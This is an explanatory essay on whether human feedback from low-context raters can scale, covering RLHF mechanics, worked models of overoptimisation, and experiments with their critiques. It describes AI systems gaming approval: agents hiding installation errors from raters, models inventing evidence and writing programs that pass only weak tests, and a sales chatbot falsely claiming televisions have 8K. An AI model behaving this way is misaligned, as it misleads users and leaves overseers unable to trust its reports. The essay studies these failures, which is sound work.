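# Whether feedback from low-context human raters can scale to more capable AI models

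## How human ratings train a model and what a low-context rater lacks

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people score highly. Developers show people samples of the model's outputs, record which ones they prefer, and adjust the model to make similar outputs more likely. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) described RLHF as the primary strategy for finetuning large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) before release.

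A low-context rater judges a model's output without the domain knowledge, time or access to facts needed to check it. Raters are often contractors, who may have only a few minutes or seconds for an answer on a subject they have never studied. This mattered less with early models because many of their mistakes were obvious. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) noted that the facts a summarising model makes up are fairly harmless and easy to spot, but they expected the errors of later systems to be subtler and to matter more. Can low-context raters still steer models that know more than they do?

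### From a comparison to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the whole procedure OpenAI used to build InstructGPT from its earlier model GPT-3. The prompts were usually requests that customers had typed into OpenAI's test interface, such as a request for a short story. A team of about 40 contractors first wrote sample answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The resulting model then produced several answers to each new prompt, and a contractor ranked between four and nine of them from best to worst. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives thirty-six, so a contractor supplies a lot of data after reading a prompt once. Other developers ask less of raters. For example, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from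 Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model from the company Anthropic and picked the better of two replies at each turn.

Raters compare answers instead of marking them because consistent marks are hard to give, as Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues found in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Even comparisons are slow to collect, though. Their summarising model went through two million practice answers, and they had 60,000 human judgments to guide it. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict what the raters would have said. It takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects these numbers to the raters' choices:

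P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 0.73, which means about 73 out of 100 raters should prefer A. A difference of 3 would raise that to 95, and equal scores mean an even split. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which popularized the present method, compares this to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' points predicts how often the stronger one wins.

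Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If the rater in the example picks B, contrary to the forecast, the correction is nearly three times as large as if they pick A. Only the differences between scores matter, so a score of 2 means that raters would tend to pick that answer over one with a score of 1, not that the answer is good or true.

In the last step the developers train the policy, which is their word for the model whose behaviour they want to change. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely in future. Without some restraint the policy can drift into odd text that the reward model happens to overrate, so the developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

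R = r − β × ln(p_new / p_start)

Here p_new is the probability of the answer under the current policy, p_start is its probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become a hundred times as likely loses 4.6 × β, which is 0.46 if β is 0.1. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from settling on one kind of answer and keeps its answers similar to those in the reward model's training data. Developers choose β. Bai and colleagues used 0.001, at which the same answer would lose less than 0.005. Whatever the value of β, the penalty measures distance from the starting model, not whether the raters were right.

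### Why judging can be easier than producing

Raters in this procedure don't need to be able to do the task, which Christiano and colleagues counted as a main attraction. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback. Few people could have demonstrated the movement by steering the robot's joints, but anyone can recognise a backflip. In their experiments, contractors received one or two sentences of instructions, compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds on average to choose.

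The advantage depends on quality being visible in the output. A rater can see whether a backflip happened, but can't so easily see whether a program is secure, or whether a translation is faithful to an original they can't read. Accepting an answer is also harder than rejecting it. A rater can reject an answer after finding one serious flaw, but to accept it with good reason they have to rule out every serious flaw, which for a long proof or program can take as much work as writing it. More time does not always help. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders and others in which people with unlimited time still missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries.

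### Knowledge, time and access

A rater may judge poorly because they lack relevant knowledge. For example, a rater might compare two smoothly written drafts of a clause in a building contract, one of which limits what the builder owes for a leaking roof to the size of the deposit. A lawyer would question that limit, but a rater without legal training may well choose whichever draft is worded more clearly. Another half hour with the text would help little, because the text doesn't contain the legal knowledge the rater needs.

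Lack of time affects even raters who have the skill. A competent programmer given ten minutes to check an 800-line program will try a few ordinary inputs and may miss a bug that appears only when a surname contains an apostrophe. Researchers sometimes limit time on purpose. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people five minutes to answer questions about a story of some 5,000 words, which ordinarily takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Many commercial raters are paid by the item, so they have an incentive to skip checks. Bai and colleagues did not expect their crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and found that the workers often preferred replies with web addresses that did not work, which they could have discovered with one click.

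A rater may also be unable to see what the model saw or did. For example, an AI agent (a model that carries out actions on a computer) might tidy a shared folder and report that all went well. A rater who reads only the report won't learn that the agent deleted a file somebody needed. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works through a similar case, in which an agent tries to install software and the installation fails. The agent can leave the error message on the screen or redirect it to a place where nobody will see it. A rater who takes a clean screen as a sign of success will prefer the run in which the agent hid the error, though both runs failed. Casper and colleagues describe something similar that happened with a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The raters saw only flat images, and the hand learned to move into their line of sight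 to the object, which looked the same to them as grasping it. Even for plain text, raters lack some facts. InstructGPT's contractors, for example, had to guess what customers meant by their prompts.

In practice these shortages overlap. A rater with a ten-thousand-line log and only three minutes to read it is hardly better off than one without the log. "Low-context" describes a rater's situation on a particular task rather than a type of person, so a surgeon is a low-context rater of computer code.

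### Three rewards and two kinds of error

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities that people tend to conflate as "reward". The true reward (they call it the oracle reward) is what the developers want, such as a correct answer. Establishing it usually takes experts with no time limit, which costs too much for training at scale. The human reward is what raters say in practice. The proxy reward is what the reward model predicts they would say, and in most RLHF it is the only one of the three that the policy trains against. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) states the premise behind this arrangement, which is that increasing a good proxy should also increase the true reward.

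Training on human ratings can fail because the reward model mispredicts the raters' judgments or because those judgments are wrong, and more data helps only with the first problem. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised their reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%, and that doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%. Accuracy in those tests meant agreement with raters, so a larger reward model trained on more ratings predicts raters' judgments better, including their mistakes.

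It can be hard to tell which gap caused an error. Bai and colleagues give an example in which a user asks how a US presidential election works. In one reply, the assistant says it doesn't know and suggests a web search. The other reply is fluent and cites a government website, but it gives the total number of electors as 270, which is the number a candidate needs to win; the total is 538. The reward model scored the second reply much higher. It may have learned the raters' tendency to favor confident detail. But people wrote both replies, and the reward model had been trained only on machine-written ones, so the error may instead come from how it handles unfamiliar text.

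Some of the raters' mistakes are random, such as misreading a line or clicking the wrong button. If each rater independently errs 30% of the time, a majority of nine raters errs only about 10% of the time. Systematic errors all lean the same way, so adding raters does not cancel them. Ziegler and colleagues told their contractors to penalise inaccurate summaries but did not tell them to penalise copying. The trained models copied whole sentences from the source text, and the contractors preferred these summaries to human-written ones, though not to a crude baseline that copied the first three sentences of the source. The researchers suspected that some contractors were using copied text as a quick sign of accuracy.

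The Bradley–Terry formula cannot separate random mistakes from shared misconceptions. If 80% of raters prefer the wrong answer, its best-fitting score is about 1.4 higher than the right answer's, and more ratings from similar people only make that estimate more certain. Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, but this accounts only for lapses of attention. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but such agreement is weak reassurance because people who share a misconception also agree. Training tends to make these errors worse, since the policy receives as much reward for an overrated answer as for a good one.

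### Where the question came from

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, named the problem scalable oversight. Their running example was an office-cleaning robot that had to learn from a few careful evaluations and many easier, imperfect ones, because people could not thoroughly evaluate every job. In that version, somebody could always judge a job correctly with enough effort. Bowman and colleagues define the harder problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires, in which case nobody may be able to evaluate the work reliably. *The Oversight Game* (2025) poses the question in much the same terms.

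In a 2021 post, *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, suggested a way to study this before such systems exist. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than a lay person but worse than an expert, which is why the method is called sandwiching. Lay participants try to get reliable work out of the model without help from experts, who only mark the result at the end. In an illustration that Bowman and colleagues take from Cotra, people with no clinical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model that has memorised a great deal of both medical research and nonsense. They are not allowed to consult a doctor or the medical literature. Their position is meant to resemble everyone's position with more capable future models, except that here experts can check whether they succeeded. The design can therefore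 test a method only on tasks where experts still know better than the model.

In *Techniques for enhancing human feedback*, a call for research proposals, Cotra argued that a powerful model trained on a simple outcome such as profit might find that theft increases profit. Human raters would mark down open theft, but a capable model might still enter into financial contracts too intricate for any rater to recognise as theft. If raters penalised everything they did not understand, the model would be much less valuable, and models trained on profit might outcompete it.

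The call listed four remedies, and much of the later research follows them. Helper models could point out flaws in an answer or fetch facts for the rater. Developers could split a hard evaluation into smaller questions that a rater can answer with confidence. They could also train a model on judgments people reached after a minute, ten minutes and an hour of thought, then test whether it does well by the standards of people who have thought for five hours. Finally, automatic checks could discard judgments that were probably wrong and give extra weight to those that were probably right. Training on longer reflection addresses lack of time, but it does little for a rater who cannot see what an agent did. A helper model cannot help that rater either unless it can read the logs.

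All of these aim to bring ratings closer to the true reward. Whether developers can make the ratings of low-context people more accurate is a separate question from whether greater accuracy is enough to keep a model that knows more than its raters doing what people want. A sandwiching experiment can measure gains in accuracy, but it bears only indirectly on the second question. A person can be optimistic about one without being optimistic about the other. Cotra, for example, asked for better ratings but has also argued that training on human feedback could end in a takeover by AI systems.

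## Theory: how training exploits the errors raters make

Suppose an expert checks a sample of ratings and finds that the raters judged 86% of a model's answers correctly. That figure covers only the answers the model gave before training. Training on the ratings makes highly rated answers more common, including wrong answers that look right. These may be rare at first, so a check made before training can badly understate the raters' error rate afterwards.

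*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue on an online forum, describes a form of adverse selection in which feedback discourages the misrepresentations that raters catch and encourages the ones they miss. The dialogue argues that over many rounds this can turn accidental misrepresentation into sophisticated deception, even if nobody intends it and the raters get no worse at their job.

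### A worked example

Suppose that before training, 60% of a model's answers are correct, and raters accept 90% of those. Another 36% are plainly wrong, and raters accept only 12% of them. The remaining 4% are wrong but convincing, and raters accept 95% of them, a slightly higher rate than for the correct ones. This might happen because, for example, a correct answer includes awkward qualifications that a convincing wrong answer can leave out.

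With the usual penalty, the policy maximises r − β × ln(p_new / p_start), where r is here the rate at which raters accept an answer. Training shifts probability towards answers with a high penalised reward, and the penalty on those answers grows as they become more common. The process settles when every answer has the same penalised reward, which happens when

new share ∝ starting share × exp(acceptance rate / β)

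Here exp(x) is e raised to the power x, and a smaller β means stronger optimisation. If β is 0.1, correct answers get a weight of 0.60 × exp(9), or about 4,862. Convincing wrong answers get 0.04 × exp(9.5), or about 534, and plainly wrong ones get about 1.2. Dividing each weight by the total gives the second row of this table.

| | Correct | Wrong but convincing | Plainly wrong | Raters accept | Raters judge rightly |
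|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 4% | 36% | 62% | 86% |
| β = 0.1 | 90% | 10% | under 0.1% | 90% | 82% |
| β = 0.02 | 55% | 45% | under 0.1% | 92% | 52% |
| β = 0.01 | 9% | 91% | under 0.1% | 95% | 13% |

Moderate training helps a great deal because it removes the plainly wrong answers. The share of correct answers peaks at about 91%, when β is near 0.17. As β falls further, training has almost nothing left to exploit except the five-point gap between convincing wrong answers and correct ones. Training multiplies the ratio of convincing wrong answers to correct ones by exp(0.05/β), which is 1.6 when β is 0.1 but 148 when β is 0.01. Once β drops below about 0.022, the model gives fewer correct answers than it did before training while acceptance keeps rising, a pattern researchers call overoptimisation.

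The raters apply the same standards in every row, but their accuracy falls from 86% to 13% because the answers they judge change. Their false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accept, changes sooner. It rises from 20% before training to about 95% at β = 0.1, because nearly all the remaining wrong answers are convincing. If raters accepted convincing wrong answers even slightly less often than correct ones, stronger optimisation would favour the correct ones instead.

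For simplicity, the example assumes that the reward model predicts acceptance perfectly, training reaches the exact optimum, and all answers of one type are alike. Its values of β can't be compared with those developers report, because reward models usually give scores on a different scale from acceptance rates.

One participant in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* asks why a reward model that is only slightly wrong should be so dangerous. The other replies that small errors are fine if the model is approximately right everywhere. The raters above are approximately right on average, but they are almost completely wrong about 4% of the answers, and training favours those answers. The first participant is not entirely convinced that the problem lies in unusual cases. At 20, they set themselves a daily page target and drifted towards lighter books, which are not unusual. They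 also point out that ratings reward a mixture of what looks good and what is good, so training should preserve some real goodness. In the example, it does at β = 0.1, but very little remains at β = 0.01.

Rating a fixed set of examples in advance doesn't avoid the problem. The dialogue considers having people score descriptions of outcomes that the policy had no part in writing, so that it couldn't learn to fool them directly. But those scores would train a reward model, and the policy would then learn to produce outputs that the reward model overrates.

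### Raters who see only part of what happened

The raters in the example can't tell some wrong answers from right ones. Lang and colleagues show that raters who reason carefully can cause similar failures if they see only part of what an agent did.

Their imaginary rater is more capable than most real ones. The rater has fixed values and sees only a log of each run. They assign a probability to each sequence of events that might have produced the log, calculate how good the run was on average across those sequences, and choose between runs according to the Bradley–Terry formula. The agent sees everything that happens. Developers collect unlimited comparisons, the same events always produce the same log, and the training method treats the rater as if they had seen everything too. These comparisons would identify the best policy if the rater had seen everything, but because they see only the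 logs, training selects the policy whose runs look best to them on average.

A run can look better or worse than it was. Averaging over all of a policy's runs gives

apparent value − true value = average overestimate − average underestimate

Suppose training selects a policy that looks better than the truly best one but is worse. The left side must then be larger for the selected policy, so raters must either overestimate it more or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues use the term deceptive inflation for cases where a policy looks better while raters overestimate it more. In overjustification, the policy gives up true value while raters underestimate it less. They prove that at least one of the two must occur whenever the best-looking policy is not the truly best one.

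The hidden installation error illustrates deceptive inflation. An agent installs graphics drivers, worth 1 point, and then tries to install CUDA, a set of tools for running programs on graphics cards. Success adds 10 points. A visible failure subtracts 5 and a concealed one subtracts 6, because the rater dislikes concealment. If the log shows only the drivers, the rater thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped there, for a total of 1, or concealed a failure, for a total of −5. The rater therefore values that log at −2, higher than the −4 for a log with a visible error.

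If the installation succeeds half the time, an agent that shows its errors is worth 3.5 on average, and the rater values it correctly. An agent that conceals them is worth 3 but appears to be worth 4.5, even though the rater already puts the chance of concealment at 50%. The rater would have to put it above five-sixths before concealing errors stopped making the agent look better. Once training has taught the agent always to attempt the installation and hide any failure, a log that mentions only the drivers always means that the installation failed, so the rater's 50% estimate is too low. A rater who knew exactly which policy they were judging and reasoned perfectly would get its average value right, but Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic.

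Overjustification happens when the rater is too suspicious. In another example, an agent has installed the programming language Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful installation leaves no message unless the agent asks for a detailed log, which the rater dislikes reading. Compared with stopping after Python, a quiet success is worth 5 points and a failure is worth −1. Suppose a detailed log reduces the value of a success by 1 point, and half of all attempts succeed. Installing quietly is then worth 2 points on average, and installing with a detailed log is worth 1.5. But suppose a rater who sees a silent log thinks there is only a 10% chance that NumPy was installed. They value a quiet success at 0.5 instead of 5, so the quiet attempt looks worse than stopping after Python. Training selects the detailed log, and the agent loses half a point of real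 value on average to prove that it did the work. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who uses an hour's meeting to go through last week's work in full, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

Training won't select the quiet installation, however much the rater trusts a silent log, because skipping NumPy produces the same silent log without the risk of a visible failure. If the rater gives a 90% chance that a silent log means success, for example, an agent that skips NumPy appears to have earned 4.5 points, so training selects skipping it.

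Lang and colleagues also trained agents in small simulations of both tasks, with an artificial rater. The agents changed behaviour at the levels of suspicion the theory predicted for CUDA, and at nearly all of those for NumPy. This confirms the calculations, but real raters may not form beliefs as the artificial one did. Lang and colleagues consider their assumptions about the rater optimistic and expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice.

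### Correcting for what the rater believed

Developers could keep the same raters and change how they interpret the ratings. If they know that a rater thought a silent log was equally likely to come from an agent that had stopped or one that was concealing something, they can treat the rating as a judgment of both possibilities, weighted equally, rather than of what the agent actually did.

Lang and colleagues tried this in four versions of the installation tasks where ordinary training had failed, and it produced the best policy in three. In the fourth, the agent still concealed its errors. A successful CUDA installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the agent has arranged to hide failures, so the rater's feedback determines only the average value of the two cases. A reward function can therefore fit the ratings perfectly while giving an enormous bonus to success with error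 messages turned off, as long as it lowers the reward for ordinary success to match. Lang and colleagues call this uncertainty the ambiguity, and even unlimited ratings don't remove it. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the ratings there were also consistent with more than one answer. They prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs lead to only small errors in the inferred values.

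*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes raters' beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a program is valid or contains a security hole, because people don't really assign probabilities to every possible course of events in a ten-thousand-line log. The rater attaches a value to each feature, and their score for an output is the sum of the values of the features they think it has. For example, developers who knew that raters thought the robot hand was grasping its object could conclude that the raters value grasping.

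In one of their examples, a rater scores pieces of code on four features: vulnerability (v), syntax errors (e), simplicity (s) and validity (c). The letters stand for the unknown values the rater attaches to them. The rater sees four pieces of code, one of which has a vulnerability they miss. Their scores are

e + c, s + c, 3e + 2c, c

The last score is for the vulnerable code, which the rater thinks is merely valid. Developers can calculate e, s and c from these scores, but v appears in none of them, so a reward function that rewards vulnerabilities fits the ratings as well as one that penalizes them.

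Now suppose the rater also notices a vulnerability in a fifth piece of code. The rater's score for it is v + c, and subtracting c gives v. If valid code adds 2 to the score and a vulnerability subtracts 10, the rater gives this code −8 and the code with the missed vulnerability 2. Developers who know what the rater missed can correct that 2 to −8, so the rater needs to recognise the problem in only some of the code.

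According to Lang and Forré, this works whenever developers can write the true features of every possible output as a weighted sum of the features the rater believed they saw in the outputs they rated. Prior knowledge can sometimes make up for features missing from the rated outputs. In another of their examples, a child called Alice rates stories, none of them scary. If developers know that a child's liking for scary stories is always equal and opposite to their liking for moral lessons, they can infer how much Alice would like a scary story from her ratings of the others.

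The method requires developers to know which features matter, which features each output has, and which ones the rater thought it had. In the code example, they have to know that the fourth piece of code is vulnerable. If they can detect such vulnerabilities reliably, they could tell the rater or penalise the code themselves. The method can still recover how much a vulnerability matters to the rater compared with simplicity, but it doesn't find vulnerabilities that nobody has noticed.

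Lang and Forré accept that developers won't know a rater's exact beliefs, or even the full list of features a rater uses. They show that a richer model of the rater can replace the true one if it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true one allows. Such a model may leave more ambiguity about the rater's values, but if it leaves none, developers can use it to infer the right values. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, because researchers have found that simple linear maps can turn some of those representations into concepts people understand. They present this as a preliminary proposal and have not tested it. The proposal depends on the AI model representing both what an output is like and what a person would mistakenly think it is like.

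### Discounting unreliable raters

A simpler approach estimates how far to trust each rating without describing what the rater believed. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper, proposes adjusting the Bradley–Terry formula to account for how closely an annotator's feedback is expected to match their true preferences. In a test where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference models gave more weight to features such as factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods did. This is encouraging, but such a model may still fail to recognise an accurate answer.

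One simple adjustment, given here only as an illustration, multiplies the difference in scores by a reliability k between 0 and 1:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (r(A) − r(B))))

With k = 1 this is the ordinary formula, and with k = 0 the rating is a coin toss. Ratings with a low k have less influence on the scores, so better-informed ratings can outweigh them. For example, a doctor's judgment of a medical answer could count for more than a novelist's.

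Discounting unreliable raters helps only if better-informed ratings exist. Suppose 80% of raters prefer a wrong answer and there is no other evidence. Lowering k from 1 to 0.5 doubles the wrong answer's lead, from about 1.4 points to about 2.8, because an 80% majority among unreliable raters implies a stronger underlying preference. To reverse that lead, developers would need to know that the raters are more likely to be wrong than right on this question, which requires information about the direction of the error as well as its size.

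### Why ratings alone can't separate values from mistakes

Each of these corrections relies on knowledge about the rater from a source other than the ratings. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows why developers can't learn a rater's mistakes from the ratings alone, however many they collect, without further assumptions. It treats a person's behaviour, which includes the ratings they give, as the result of what the person wants and a "planner", the process that turns wants into actions, biases included.

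Suppose raters regularly prefer fluent wrong answers to clumsy right ones. They may want true answers and mistake fluency for truth, or they may want fluent answers and recognise them accurately. They may even want false answers and be good at spotting them. These explanations all predict the same ratings, so collecting more ratings can't show which is correct. More generally, any set of wants is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable "planner", or account of how the person's wants lead to actions. The problem remains even if, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume, the observer knows exactly how the person acts in every situation.

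When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and argue that this doesn't help either. One very short explanation is that the person wants nothing and happens to behave this way. Another is that the person wants to do exactly what they do and never makes a mistake. Each requires little more than a description of the behaviour. A realistic explanation has to describe the person's values and biases separately, so it is likely to be longer. Every explanation also has a mirror image of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite and systematically acts against their own wishes. These arguments are partly informal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and an odd enough language could make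 the realistic explanation the shortest.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that inferring people's preferences from their behavior requires "normative assumptions" about what they want or how they err, which observation alone can't supply. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody else is being irrational. Some are easy to accept. If a rater judges an answer about the dose of a medicine, developers can safely assume that the rater wants the dose to be right, and can count a preference for the fluent wrong answer as a mistake. Their difficulty is finding out which dose is right. If the rater judges how blunt a reply to a grieving person should be, developers may not agree on what counts as a mistake.

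### What the theory leaves open

Results like these can show that a failure is possible and under what conditions it follows. The theorem on partial observation shows that careful reasoning and unlimited data don't always protect raters from misleading behaviour. It doesn't show how often the best-looking policy differs from the best one, or how much worse it is when they differ. A policy that wastes a few lines of log on needless detail and one that wastes a month of work both meet the definition of overjustification. The theorem also describes the end point of perfect training, and real training stops earlier.

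The worked example is just as sensitive to its invented inputs. If only 0.4% of the original answers were convincing but wrong, instead of 4%, and plainly wrong answers made up the difference, the model trained at β = 0.02 would be correct about 92% of the time instead of 55%. Whether a real model would be closer to 92% or 55% depends on how often it makes convincing errors, how much raters like them, and how hard developers train it, all of which have to be measured.

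## Experiments that train a model on approval and then test the raters

Wen and colleagues tested whether training a model on approval makes people worse at judging it. They trained two small language models (about 7 billion parameters each) and asked people to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which was which. The outputs came from two tasks with known right answers, so the researchers could count the raters' mistakes.

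One model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). For each question, it chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct answer, and the alternative was the most tempting wrong one. The other model wrote Python programs to solve assigned problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with its problem, an average of 34 tests.

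The raters judged outputs for 250 problems on each task. Thirty-five readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students, could see the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own inputs. Raters earned more money for correct judgments. The researchers initially hired 45 readers and 20 students and dropped those who did badly or carelessly in a practice round, so the rest were probably more careful than typical crowdworkers.

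The researchers trained the question model in two separate runs, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgments of similar answers and arguments in an earlier study, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two chatbots. There were too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers simulated a rater instead. Students in a pilot study had checked each program with only 2.4 simple tests on average, so the simulated rater approved any program that passed the two easiest tests. Its verdicts correlated with the students' verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between students.

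### Approval rose but correctness did not

In all three runs, people approved more of the model's outputs after training, while the share of correct outputs barely changed.

| Training run | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, earlier judgments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
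| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than tossing a coin. The false positive rate covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so it rose because the wrong outputs became more convincing, not because the model failed on different problems.

Error rates rose for 71% of the readers in the first run, 76% in the second, and 90% of the students, so a few gullible raters can't explain the result. The raters didn't try less hard either. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). With only ten students, though, the result for programs barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

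The question model made up evidence both before and after training. This evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical at first, but after training the model produced plausible statistics and well-chosen quotations. Its arguments also became more consistent. Earlier ones had sometimes begun by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made them easy to reject.

Wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five tests that a student wrote, while wrong programs from the starting model typically failed the first. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests and the starting model's passed 58.3%, yet only the trained model's program passed the student's tests. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Students who couldn't follow the code relied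 on simple tests, which the model had learned to pass during training.

Developers who check a few outputs by hand could be misled in the same way. The researchers also tried a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity. Such probes work almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but this one did little better than guessing on the model trained on approval.

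### A comparison run with the true reward

To test whether the flawed rewards were responsible, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with the true reward. They rewarded the question model only for choosing the correct answer, and the programming model only for passing every test. People then judged the outputs on 160 of the 250 problems. Correctness improved, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards.

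On the questions, this comparison is less clean than it looks because the true reward depended only on the choice of answer and did not favor better arguments. The model's arguments were generally unconvincing, and raters often marked themselves unsure, which the researchers counted as not approving. A model rewarded for both correct answers and good arguments might have misled people more. The programs avoid this problem because they had no separate argument. On the programs, the students became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. This is fairly good evidence that the two-test reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, taught the model to produce programs that fooled them.

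### What the question model could see

Problems in the training code make the question-answering results harder to interpret. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports that the code cut each passage off after about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length, and gave the reward models none of the passage. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages were enough to determine the right answer, and it rated them insufficient for 88.6% of the training examples.

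The question model therefore usually had to guess, and the reward model couldn't detect whether the guess was right. The question model's accuracy was about 52% before training on the Chatbot Arena reward and 50% afterwards, no better than chance with two possible answers. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code themselves, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The human raters had the whole passage, so they had more information than the model did during training, whereas the worry about more capable models is that they will have more information than their raters.

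Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena run with a newer model, Llama 3.1, which could take in the whole passage. They also gave the passage to the reward model and had the question model reason before answering instead of afterwards. Accuracy rose during training from below 50% to about 70%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, whereas it had fallen with the original code. The original decline must therefore have depended partly on the older model or its prompts.

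They did not test human raters, which matters most for the version with cut passages. They counted a run as exploiting the reward only if the reward rose while accuracy fell. A model that kept guessing but learned to defend its guesses more persuasively would not be counted, and Wen and colleagues originally reported something close to this.

Wen and colleagues replied in the forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They said they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article, and that many companies also have to cut long texts during training. Chandna and colleagues objected that the paper mentions neither choice, and that judges in the earlier research it drew on had help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

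The reply is reasonable about the reward model, since low-context raters often judge an answer without reading its sources, although most can look something up. It is less convincing about the question model, because a developer who wanted correct answers would not normally hide the information needed to find them. The question results show that a model can learn to argue convincingly when neither it nor the reward model can tell which answer is right. They provide little evidence about a model that knows the right answer.

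The programming task had milder versions of the same problems. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this task, but said they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. If the comparison run with the true reward had the same limits, the limits can't explain why only the two-test reward misled students so much. The program results are therefore the stronger evidence that training on a weak check can mislead the people who use it, but they come from one small model, ten students and a reward that only imitated human judgment.

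Both sides agree that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead. Chandna and colleagues accept that this has happened in released products trained on users' feedback, but they doubt that the experiment shows how large the effect is in ordinary training with hired raters.

### When the model knows more than the rater

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots that did have the right answer. The chatbots, built on Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, advised customers on, for example, which of three televisions to buy. They had a table of every product's features that the customer could not see. A larger model played the customer, deciding what to buy and then judging which of two conversations with the chatbot was better.

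The researchers scored each purchase separately. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked a feature the customer needed scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid, so a customer who paid $500 when a $400 television would have done scored 0.8. When the simulated customers rated the chatbot before learning how their purchases had turned out, their satisfaction rose throughout training while their average purchase score fell below zero, which is worse than buying nothing. In one conversation, the customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the trained chatbot claimed that two of the three available televisions had it, though none did.

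Liang and colleagues then let the simulated customer learn something about how the purchase had turned out before rating the conversation. Satisfaction and purchase scores now rose together, and the chatbot admitted that none of the televisions had 8K resolution. This suggests that the customer's missing information was the cause, because the chatbot could have given the honest answer before. However, the customers in training were simulated, and an AI model may believe a sales pitch more readily than a person would. In a separate online study, people also made better decisions and were more satisfied when they used chatbots trained on the delayed ratings.

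Other researchers have rewarded models for changing people's beliefs, a goal that differs from winning approval but can also conflict with the truth. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in Britain took part in experiments in which AI models tried to change their minds about political issues. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift a person's opinion. At each turn, the AI model drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model picked the one with the largest predicted effect.

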